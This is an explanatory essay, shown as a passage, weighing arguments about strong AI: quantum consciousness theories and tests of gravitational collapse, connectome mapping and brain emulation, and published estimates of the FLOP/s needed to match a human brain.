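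The chemist Warren Warren, an expert on such signals, disagreed. MRI is very sensitive to motion, and the heartbeat makes the brain pulsate and moves blood and other fluid. Ordinary magnetic forces between distant nuclei can also produce signals like those Kerskens and López Pérez recorded. According to Ma and Wang, Warren argued that small changes to the scanner sequence could create or remove the signal. Wiest objects that Warren did not offer a full alternative explanation for the observations, and Kerskens and López Pérez replied that their controls were adequate.

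The burden of proof is on the people who claim entanglement, because their argument works only if they have excluded every classical source. Running the same sequence on a container of fluid that pulsates like a brain would be a useful check. When Ma and Wang's review appeared in April 2026, more than three years after the first report, no other group had published a peer-reviewed replication. The connection with sleep and memory doesn't settle the question, because heartbeat and blood flow also change during sleep and with age.

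### Searching for gravitational collapse

Orch OR also depends on gravity collapsing superpositions, which physicists can test for without studying brains. Before Penrose, the physicist Lajos Diósi proposed a model with nearly the same formula for the collapse time. In Diósi's model, collapses happen at random and constantly jolt particles a little. Charged particles give off radiation when their motion changes, so ordinary matter should emit very faint X-rays and gamma rays.

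Sandro Donadi, Diósi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where about 1,400 metres of rock block most cosmic rays. The expected amount depends on how widely the model spreads the mass of each nucleus, because more compact masses collapse faster and radiate more. The simplest version of the model uses the width over which quantum mechanics already spreads the nucleus, about 0.005 nanometres in a cold germanium crystal. In 2021 the team reported so little radiation that the width had to be at least 0.054 nanometres. This excluded the simplest version, but not versions in which the width is an adjustable number. In 2025 physicists working with XENONnT, a dark matter detector in the same laboratory, reported a limit about five times as strict as the best earlier one.

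In 2022, Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi and colleagues applied the Gran Sasso result to Orch OR. They concluded that if the theory relies on this kind of collapse, it is highly implausible in every case they analysed.

Hameroff and Penrose's figure of a billion tubulins depends on each nucleus moving completely clear of its old position. If the mass of each nucleus is instead spread over 0.054 nanometres, a move of a few femtometres hardly changes how that mass is distributed. A rough calculation then gives at least 10²² tubulins for a collapse after half a second, about a thousand times as many as the brain contains. If the nuclei move 0.2 nanometres, the same calculation gives only tens of trillions of tubulins, but Hagan and colleagues' formula then gives an unshielded coherence time of less than a billionth of a second.

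The experiment tested Diósi's model, not Penrose's. Penrose never specified a process that would jolt particles and make them radiate, so detectors of this kind can't exclude his proposal, but it still has no experimental support. Neven and colleagues, who were inspired by Penrose, removed gravity from their theory, partly because the first searches for such a collapse had found nothing. Roeloffs and Tuszynski also defend quantum states in microtubules but suggest that the brain may not need gravitational collapse or any other new physics. If they are right, a Turing machine could in principle simulate the brain, and Penrose's reason for thinking otherwise would no longer hold.

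Finding the radiation would not have confirmed Penrose's main claim either, because collapse in Diósi's model is random, and his claim requires outcomes that follow a non-computable law.

### How strong is the combined case?

Wiest combines these results into one case. Anaesthetics seem to act on microtubules, microtubules show quantum effects at room temperature, and brain scans suggest a large entangled state that comes and goes with consciousness. Wiest adds evidence from psychology. People often judge it more likely that a woman is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which breaks the ordinary rules of probability. The mathematics of quantum theory can describe such judgements, and has correctly predicted how the order of two questions affects people's answers. But Roeloffs and Tuszynski, who share much of Wiest's outlook, point out that this mathematics can succeed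 without quantum processes in the brain, since an ordinary computer can apply the same formulas.

Wiest also suggests that quantum states could give the brain a better memory. In a standard model of associative memory, a network of 100 neurons can reliably store perhaps 15 or 20 patterns, while a quantum version could store exponentially more. However, computer scientists have since designed classical networks that combine signals differently and whose capacity also grows exponentially, so the standard model's low limit doesn't apply to classical machines in general.

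The main weakness of the combined case is that the results concern different things. The optical experiments involve excited electrons in tryptophan, the xenon study involves the spins of xenon nuclei, and the brain scans involve hydrogen nuclei in water. A quantum effect in one of these doesn't make a quantum state in another more likely. The state Orch OR needs is also different. It is a superposition of tubulins with enough displaced mass to collapse under gravity, and exciting an electron in tryptophan moves very little mass. Sergi, Messina and colleagues (2025) want to strengthen the theory, but they acknowledge in *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* that it relies on entanglement between the microtubules of different neurons, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

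Ma and Wang reviewed the proposals involving microtubules, nuclear spins and the brain scans. They asked whether each proposal is physically feasible in warm tissue, whether it explains why a quantum process should feel like anything, and whether experiments could distinguish it from a classical alternative. No proposal convincingly met all three conditions. They think microtubules have the most developed body of experiments, and want independent laboratories to publish their hypotheses and analysis methods in advance and to report negative results. Their verdict seems reasonable, and it is generous to Orch OR on the mouse study.

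Ma and Wang's second condition matters for consciousness but not for strong AI. For strong AI, the important evidence would show that quantum states change what people can do.

### From the brain to machines

No experiment has shown that the brain performs quantum computation, or that thought depends on physics that no computer could simulate. The xenon result is the best candidate for a real quantum effect on behaviour, and if the radical-pair explanation is correct, ordinary quantum mechanics explains it.

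Neven and colleagues propose a more decisive experiment. Two qubits would each interact with the same piece of biological material, such as a microtubule, a single neuron or an organoid, but not with each other. If the qubits became entangled, the material must have carried a quantum connection. The reasoning is the same as in the brain-scan study, but the experimenters would prepare and measure the qubits themselves. They could also remove the material and check that the qubits no longer became entangled.

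A positive result would show that living tissue can carry entanglement, but not that brains use it for thinking. To show that, experimenters would have to disrupt the quantum state in a working brain without changing its ordinary chemistry or electrical activity, and find that the person or animal could no longer do some task. Neven and colleagues propose eventually linking a human brain to a quantum computer and asking whether the person's experience becomes richer. They call this technically very challenging, and it would test a theory of experience more than a theory of ability.

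Evidence for Penrose's non-computable process would be even harder to obtain. Physicists would first have to observe gravity collapsing a quantum state, then find that the outcomes depart from the random pattern that quantum mechanics predicts. They would also need a well-tested law of collapse that implies non-computability, because no finite list of outcomes can prove that a process is non-computable. Penrose has not yet formulated such a law.

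Neven and colleagues give no date for either of their experiments. The closest thing to a forecast is Khan and colleagues' hope that some people now alive will see conclusive tests of quantum consciousness. Supporters of quantum theories of consciousness don't necessarily expect these theories to limit what computers can do. Neven and colleagues, for example, conclude that "Turing machines have become intelligent but may never become conscious".

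## Must the brain be understood before its abilities can be built?

Even if thought needs no exotic physics, someone still has to work out how to make a computer do what brains do. Allen and Greaves expected this to take a very long time. Reduced to its steps, their kind of argument is:

1. Human-level intelligence is known only from brains.
2. Nobody understands how brains produce it.
3. So nobody can build strong AI until neuroscientists find out.

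The second step is true, but the conclusion follows only if engineers can't produce an ability they don't understand. Evolution produced brains without understanding anything. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin made a similar point in 1977 when he said, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly" (quoted in Rapaport, 2023, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*).

The argument also treats two projects as one. The first is to copy a brain in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. The second is to match what people can do by any means that works. Copying doesn't require a theory of thought, just as someone can photocopy a letter in Hungarian without being able to read it. But whoever copies a brain must know which details to include, and they can learn that only from neuroscience. Matching people's abilities might require much less neuroscience, or none.

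### Mapping brains

A copy would start from a connectome, a map of neurons and their connections. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The table shows how far this work has got, based mostly on *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

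| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Most complete map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 in the whole body | Whole nervous system, several times over |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, corrections unfinished |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain |

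John White and colleagues published the worm's connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work. Nobody can yet simulate everything the worm does. The best recent attempt, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of the neurons in detail and connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm wriggles towards a chemical in a zigzag, as real worms do, but it can't learn. Progress has been slow partly because there are too few suitable recordings. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) explains that the existing datasets are too small for a model of the whole worm and come from different animals. Another group trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and these could predict the worms' neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. If the group's scaling trend holds, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

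Efforts to model the fly's brain have gone better. In 2024 the FlyWire project completed a map of an adult female's brain, with more than 50 million synapses, after 33 person-years of corrections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model in which each neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. They took the number of synapses in each connection from the map and multiplied all of these numbers by a single factor, chosen so that a strong taste of sugar made one feeding neuron fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. The model got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right, most of them about feeding and grooming.

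That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but its neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them, its connections never change, and the tests concerned circuits that biologists already knew well. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues instead took the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and used machine learning to find the missing connection strengths by training the network to detect motion in film clips. Many of the simulated neurons came to respond as the real ones do, although the team had trained the network only to detect motion.

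*See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord that the Janelia Research Campus, Google and partners presented in September 2026. The map includes all 166,000 neurons and lets researchers compare the male brain directly with the female one, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Another fly map, published in June that year, traces how the nervous system connects with the rest of the body. It suggests that local circuits share the control of behaviour, as The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports, so a copied brain may need a copied body too.

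In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and says it builds on earlier connectome-based models such as Lappalainen's. Those earlier models fall well short of what Zanichelli and colleagues call a minimal brain emulation, which needs connections that grow and disappear, several interacting chemical modulators, and neurons divided into compartments.

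Work on mammals is at a much earlier stage. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons there while the mouse was alive, so researchers can compare the neurons' wiring with their activity. The same year, the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese colleagues used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate an entire mouse cortex at rest, including the branches of individual neurons. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex, so researchers have to estimate most of the wiring in a model of this size from samples. In the human sample, people have fully corrected the reconstructions of only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

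### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A complete connectome would still not be enough to run a brain. Most current maps lack at least the following:

- How strongly each synapse acts. Electron microscopes show a synapse's size, but they reveal little about its receptors, which help to determine its effect.
- Chemical signals that spread beyond synapses. The worm alone has over 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that can change how neurons behave for seconds or hours.
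- Many of the gap junctions, through which current passes directly from one neuron to another.
- What the glial cells do. These cells surround neurons, supply them and clear away used signalling chemicals, and nobody knows how much of this a model needs.
- The rules by which synapses change with experience.

An experiment on worms shows that such omissions matter. Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, because neurons also influenced each other through chemicals released outside synapses.

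The learning rules are probably the hardest to find. Because electron microscopy destroys the tissue, researchers get only one picture of each brain and can't watch the same synapses change over days. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that a copy without these rules might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could form no new memories. With slightly wrong rules, it might stay coherent but gradually drift away from the original person, much as long-term drug use can change someone. That drift would be a serious failure for anyone hoping to preserve a particular person, but it would matter less for strong AI, provided the copy stayed capable.

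Some of the missing details may be unimportant, but nobody knows which. Zanichelli and colleagues propose finding out by collecting complete data on wiring, activity and molecules from the same individual worms, fish and flies. They consider the shortage of such data a more fundamental obstacle than limited computing power.

### Would complete data be enough?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested their field's methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that people already understood completely. It dates from the 1970s and ran early home computers and video games. They simulated its 3,510 transistors running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. This gave them a perfect wiring diagram and recording of every part, which no neuroscientist has ever had for a brain.

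They then removed the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of about 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while removing any one of about as many others made no difference. Some transistors were essential to only one game. Each of these does some simple operation that the other games happen not to need, so it would be a mistake to call one a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although no transistor serves to represent brightness. None of the methods revealed how the chip is organised, including its registers, its arithmetic unit and its cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions.

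Chips differ from brains, so some methods may suit brains better. Brains often keep working when they lose a few cells, for example, whereas a chip may fail when it loses one transistor. Still, the study supports Allen and Greaves on an important point by showing that more data doesn't automatically bring understanding.

It also counts against the idea that a system must be understood before it can be copied. The simulation came from a project whose members photographed the chip's surface and traced its wires, which is roughly how researchers make a connectome. The simulation ran the games correctly, and building it required knowing how a transistor works but not what each one was for. Similarly, a working copy of a brain would require a good account of neurons and synapses, but not necessarily of thought.

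A neuron is far more complicated than a transistor. It is also more complicated than a unit in an artificial network, and in 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues measured by how much. They trained artificial networks to predict the firing of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron, the main type of cell in the cortex. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the networks needed five to eight hidden layers to imitate it well. A McCulloch–Pitts unit, which only compares a weighted sum with a threshold, is therefore a very crude model of a neuron.

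Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors. These let current through only when a chemical signal arrives at a patch of membrane that is already excited, so several inputs that reach one branch together can have a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed this interaction from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer could imitate the neuron.

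The finding makes copying a brain look more computationally demanding, but not impossible. The artificial network predicted the neuron's firing without simulating its channels and membranes, so a copy might be able to leave out a lot of biology. But the neuron was simulated and had fixed synapses. A living neuron changes as it learns, and the experiment did not test whether a network could imitate those changes.

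### Is the brain too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist and entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, think that more neuroscience will never solve the problem. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), argue as follows:

1. Strong AI requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
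3. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So strong AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean something like turbulent water, which obeys the laws of physics but can't be predicted from them in detail. Average behaviour is a poor guide to such a system, and what it does next depends on more than its last step or two, so data about its past may not show what it will do in future. Landgrebe and Smith distinguish what is impossible with today's technology from what contradicts the laws of physics and from what mathematics rules out. They put strong AI in the last group, along with a program that solves the halting problem. They think engineers will never match even a crow, and they compare the hope of doing so to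 the search for a perpetual motion machine.

Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith have not shown this. They have no proof about brains comparable to Turing's proof about the halting problem. They examine the existing kinds of model and argue that each one fails. To rule out new kinds, they appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought that no one would ever develop the necessary mathematics. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. He also points out that Landgrebe and Smith's main source on complex systems, a textbook, states that "complex systems are algorithmic".

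Step 3 asks for too much. A simulated brain could behave like some intelligent person without predicting what any actual person would do, just as a simulated coin doesn't have to predict any real toss. People don't predict the world perfectly either. Rapaport argues that all thinking relies on partial models, and that leaving things out makes thinking manageable. For example, a balloonist who tried to follow every atom of gas would be unable to fly the balloon.

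Step 2 is weaker still. Landgrebe and Smith consider other routes to strong AI and reject them, but Rapaport compares their conclusion to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. They were most confident in rejecting neural networks, writing that it was "impossible to even begin to collect" the data needed to train one to respond suitably in any conversation. In 2023, Rapaport conceded that ChatGPT arguably did respond suitably, though he denied that it understood anything. Even if he is right about understanding, their prediction was about performance, and chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject.

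Landgrebe and Smith claim a limit in principle, but they show only that nobody yet has a good mathematical model of the brain. This gap in knowledge mainly limits attempts to copy the brain.

### How much has AI taken from neuroscience?

Researchers pursuing the other project, matching people's abilities by any means, have borrowed some important ideas from brain science. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) trace several of them. McCulloch and Pitts introduced the artificial neuron in 1943. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the connection between two brain cells grows stronger when one repeatedly helps make the other fire, which encouraged the idea that a network could learn by adjusting its connections. Later, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the visual system processes images in stages, from simple features to more complex ones. Their finding inspired convolutional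 networks, which greatly improved image recognition in the 2010s.

These borrowings were simple ideas from early neuroscience, and engineers could use them without knowing how the brain thinks. Most of what came later owed less to biology. Engineers usually train networks by backpropagation, which uses calculus to work backwards from an error and find how much each connection contributed to it. Patel and colleagues list this as a difference between artificial networks and brains, whose synapses seem to change by more local rules. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, came from machine translation research in 2017. Shankar and colleagues write that its attention mechanism, which weighs how relevant each word is to the others, mirrors processes in the cortex, though this resemblance doesn't show that the designers got the idea from the brain. Large collections of text and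 fast graphics chips mattered at least as much, and neither came from neuroscience.

The forum post on brain emulation includes a rough estimate that spending $100 million on emulation before strong AI exists would make strong AI arrive about a day sooner on average. The estimate deserves little weight because it depends on many guesses and comes from an appendix that Claude mostly wrote.

Better evidence comes from how engineers make modern AI. They choose a network's general design and training method, and training then sets billions of connection strengths. Nobody fully understands how the finished network works, so engineers have produced abilities they don't understand in either people or machines. Nobody had to understand how mathematicians' brains work before Claude could help Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

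### Learning from little data

Success at some tasks doesn't show that the same methods will be enough for all of them. Shankar and colleagues think brain science could help to fix weaknesses of current AI, including its trouble with reasoning about causes, acting through a body, and learning new things continually without losing old ones. An artificial network that trains on a new task can overwrite the connections it needed for an earlier one, whereas people can learn Spanish without forgetting how to drive.

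The most striking difference is how much data learning takes. A child may hear something like 100 million words by adolescence, while developers train large language models on trillions. Learning from a few examples is itself an ability, so a machine without it would not be strong AI. People need it whenever they start an unusual job or meet a problem that nobody has written about.

Patel and colleagues point out that the comparison is not quite fair, because evolution has in a sense already trained the brain. However, the human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, so it can store at most about 750 megabytes. That is far less than the text used to train a language model, and only part of the genome concerns the brain. Evolution must therefore have passed on something much more compact than a large store of facts, such as a good arrangement of neurons and good rules for learning.

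This is the best reason to think that AI still needs neuroscience. If brains use a better learning method, studying them is an obvious way to find it. But engineers might discover it, or another that works as well, through their own experiments, as they did with backpropagation and the transformer. They can also reduce the need for a better method, because a model already trained on an enormous amount of text can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. It doesn't keep what it learned, though, unless someone stores it or trains the model again. Brain science might therefore shorten the search for strong AI, but nobody has shown that it is necessary.

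### When might someone emulate a brain?

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University made the first detailed forecast in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). They didn't know how much detail an emulation would need, so they considered a series of levels. For each level, they estimated when a $1 million computer could emulate a human brain, assuming hardware kept improving as it had before.

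| What the emulation includes | Year |
| --- | --- |
| Neurons as simple units that fire | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron's branches | 2033 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell | 2044 |
| Amounts of each protein | 2048 |
| States of groups of proteins | 2052 |
| Positions of those groups | 2063 |
| Every molecule separately | 2111 |

Most of the experts at a workshop that Sandberg and Bostrom held expected one of the first three levels in the table to be enough. The dates cover only hardware, not the time needed to scan a brain or learn how its parts work. No one had emulated even a worm by the end of 2019. Researchers have since run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, with simplified neurons, but they lacked the data to make the simulations behave like a human brain.

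More recent forecasts therefore give more weight to data. According to the website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, faithful emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies, bees and small fish, could be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human brain simulation as "likely a few decades away". Neuroscientists would learn a great deal from an emulated bee brain, but it would not be strong AI.

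Cost explains much of the gap between bees and people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm connectome and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the same research, projects that the cost will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total to about $86 billion. The cost also depends heavily on automation. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust that photographing a mouse's brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that paying people to correct the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

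Even if brain maps became cheap, researchers would still lack recordings of neural activity. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once in enough detail to distinguish single neurons and single pulses, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals. Emulating a human brain will probably require inferring how its neurons behave from their structure, using rules worked out in smaller animals.

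According to the forum post, strong AI should arrive within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, so a human emulation would most likely come later. Advanced AI could then do much of the research, but the post's author doubts it could finish in much less than a year, because someone would still have to grow neurons, test the method on mice, and slice and scan a human brain, which might take a year with 16,000 microscopes. AI has already helped make neurons cheaper to map by tracing them automatically, so neuroscience may come to depend on AI more than the reverse.

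## How much computing power would match a brain?

Whether engineers copy a brain or match its abilities in some other way, they need a fast enough computer. If it had to be far faster than anything people could afford to build, strong AI might never arrive, even if it were possible in principle. Some estimates of the brain's computing power imply that the computer would have to be that fast, while others suggest that a single chip would be enough.

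People usually state these estimates in FLOP/s. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as adding 2.5 and 0.13, and FLOP/s is the number of them a computer does each second. For the most thorough review, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He looked for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for any task a human brain can do, given the right software. The smallest sufficient number could be much lower. Carlsmith compares his estimate to a count of the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need fewer.

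### Counting signals at synapses

The commonest method counts the pulses that arrive at synapses:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × pulses per second at each synapse × FLOP per pulse.

In the simplest model, a pulse that reaches a synapse raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can do that with one addition. If a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and each receives one pulse a second, the total is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The other rows of the table each change one input.

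| Change | FLOP/s |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁵ synapses | 10¹⁵ |
| One pulse every ten seconds | 10¹³ |
| 100 pulses a second | 10¹⁶ |
| 100 FLOP per pulse | 10¹⁶ |
| One FLOP per synapse every millisecond, pulse or no pulse | 10¹⁷ |

Most published counts of synapses lie between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. The brain doesn't have enough energy for its neurons to average more than 100 pulses a second, although some neurons can fire that fast and several older estimates assumed that average. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 pulses a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and that 13 would use more than the whole body. Carlsmith therefore assumes an average of between 0.1 and 1 pulses a second per neuron.

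The number of FLOP per pulse is harder to settle. A synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP to reproduce this. Carlsmith allows up to 100, to leave a margin for anything else the simple model misses. Together, these inputs give a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

A simulation also has to work out when each neuron fires. For 10¹¹ neurons, this takes about 10¹³ FLOP/s with very simple units that update every 10 milliseconds. It takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the currents through a neuron's membrane, updated every tenth of a millisecond. Most of the learning rules that Carlsmith considered would multiply the computation a network needs by a fairly small factor, so he kept the same overall range.

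### Scaling up from the retina

The retina contains a small piece of nervous tissue whose job people understand fairly well. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used it to estimate the power of the whole brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each one reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image.
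2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
3. The retina does this about ten times a second, which makes a billion instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

An instruction is roughly comparable to a FLOP. The last step depends on what "large" means. In a later version, quoted by the Foresight Institute, Moravec used weight and got a similar factor of 75,000. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier used the number of neurons and got only 10¹³. Scaling by synapses could give 10¹⁵.

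The retina also does more than Moravec counted, such as anticipating where a moving object will be and adapting to changes in light. Researchers have since trained artificial networks to predict the signals that individual retinal cells send to the brain. With that much computation per cell, a whole retina would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a whole brain 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gives these figures little weight, because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large. On the other hand, the retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, so scaling up from the retina might leave out much of the computation needed for learning.

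### Comparing brains with artificial networks

Another method starts from a program that already does something people do. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network from 2019, uses about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For a middle estimate, Carlsmith assumes that a network would have to be 100 times as large to recognise images as reliably as people do, and that this task takes up 1 per cent of the visual cortex's capacity, or between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain's. This gives between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other plausible assumptions give figures from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

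This method is hard to apply because no part of the brain only classifies pictures. In mice, even the first visual area of the cortex responds to the animal's own movements and to where it thinks it is in a maze. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. Eric Drexler used the same method in 2019. He assumed that speech recognition takes up at least 0.1 per cent of the brain and translation about 1 per cent, which gave estimates of 10¹² and 10¹³ FLOP/s respectively.

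### Limits from energy and communication

The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If one FLOP does at least as much computation as erasing one bit, a computer needs no more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to match the brain.

In theory, a machine can compute while erasing almost no information, so that assumption isn't a law of physics. But such a machine would have to waste hardly any energy, whereas a single pulse from a neuron in the cortex uses over ten billion times the minimum needed to erase one bit. Carlsmith estimates a less than 10 per cent chance that matching a brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

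AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared how fast brains and supercomputers pass messages around a network. The supercomputers it looked at did 500 to 600 FLOP for every message. If brains had the same ratio, they would do between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. However, the ratio reflects engineers' design choices in a handful of machines, and brains may have evolved a very different one.

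### Why the estimates differ so much

The table compares the best-known estimates, treating instructions and calculations as FLOP. Carlsmith reports the figures for Kurzweil, Dettmers, and Sandberg and Bostrom.

| Source | FLOP/s |
| --- | --- |
| Moravec | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁶, or up to 10¹⁹ to reproduce a personality |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³, depending on the level of detail |
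| Dettmers | 10²¹ |
| Carlsmith | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, with 10¹⁵ more likely than not to be enough |

Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest figure is for modelling whole populations of neurons, and their highest is for modelling the random behaviour of every molecule. The experts at their workshop mostly expected the answer to lie between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵. These figures are for emulating a brain, which may take far more computation than matching its abilities.

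Much of the remaining disagreement is about dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Counting pulses at synapses gives a fair estimate of the computation needed if dendrites simply pass signals on, but an underestimate if each branch processes its own signals first. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network to imitate one neuron of the cortex. It needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which scales to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain, although the team thought a smaller network might do as well.

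Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, also accounted for dendrites when he estimated the brain's computing power at 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2015. He multiplied the number of synapses by the number of dendritic branches, and by 25 to allow for the effects of recent signals. The result was nearly two million times the practical speed he gave for the fastest computer of 2013, and he concluded that machines were unlikely to overtake people this century.

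Dettmers's figure counts an operation for every possible pair of a synapse and a branch, but each synapse sits on only one branch. A neuron with 1,000 inputs and 10 branches has 10,000 such pairs. In an example of Carlsmith's, a program adds up the inputs on each branch, transforms each total, and then combines the ten results. This takes 1,120 FLOP, compared with 1,010 if the neuron had no separate branches. A program can also keep an updated record of the neuron's present state instead of going back over recent signals, and most synapses are silent at any given moment. Allowing for all this cuts Dettmers's figure by a factor of roughly 50,000, to about 2 × 10¹⁶.

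Dettmers thought 10²¹ was an underestimate, because it left out the work of proteins and genes inside the cell. Many of these processes take seconds or longer, so a simulation might not have to update them often. Still, the low estimates have a similar weakness, because they include computation only when a pulse arrives. If a program had to recalculate every branch each millisecond, it could need a hundred times as much computation or more.

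How short a program's time steps must be to simulate a brain depends on how much the exact timing of neurons' pulses matters. Some neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds. In many other parts of the brain, only the average firing rate may matter, so a program could take longer steps.

It is also unclear whether a program has to represent every neuron. One study found that about ten variables describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons, perhaps because many unreliable cells do the same job together. If a program doesn't have to represent each cell, fewer than 10¹³ FLOP/s might be enough. Estimates based on simulating every part can be far too high. A program that simulated every transistor of the 6502, the chip that Jonas and Kording studied, ran a thousand times slower than the real chip, on a computer whose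 clock was a thousand times faster. An estimate of the 6502's computing power based on that program would be about a million times too high.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes takes Carlsmith's lower inputs and calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound on the computing power AGI would need. He gives a 75 per cent chance that one gaming computer from 2023 could run an AI as good at science as John von Neumann. Part of his case is that a program written for silicon would need perhaps 100 times less computation than a simulation of neurons, though he doesn't justify that figure. As a matter of engineering, it seems right to me that such a program would need less, but nobody has tested this on anything like a whole brain.

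### Comparison with present machines

Many AI data centres in 2026 use Nvidia's B200 chip. According to Nvidia's specifications, it can do about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which Carlsmith guesses are precise enough to represent synapses.

| FLOP/s for a brain | B200 chips |
| --- | --- |
| 10¹⁵ | A quarter of one |
| 10¹⁷ | 22 |
| 10²¹ | 220,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 2.2 billion |

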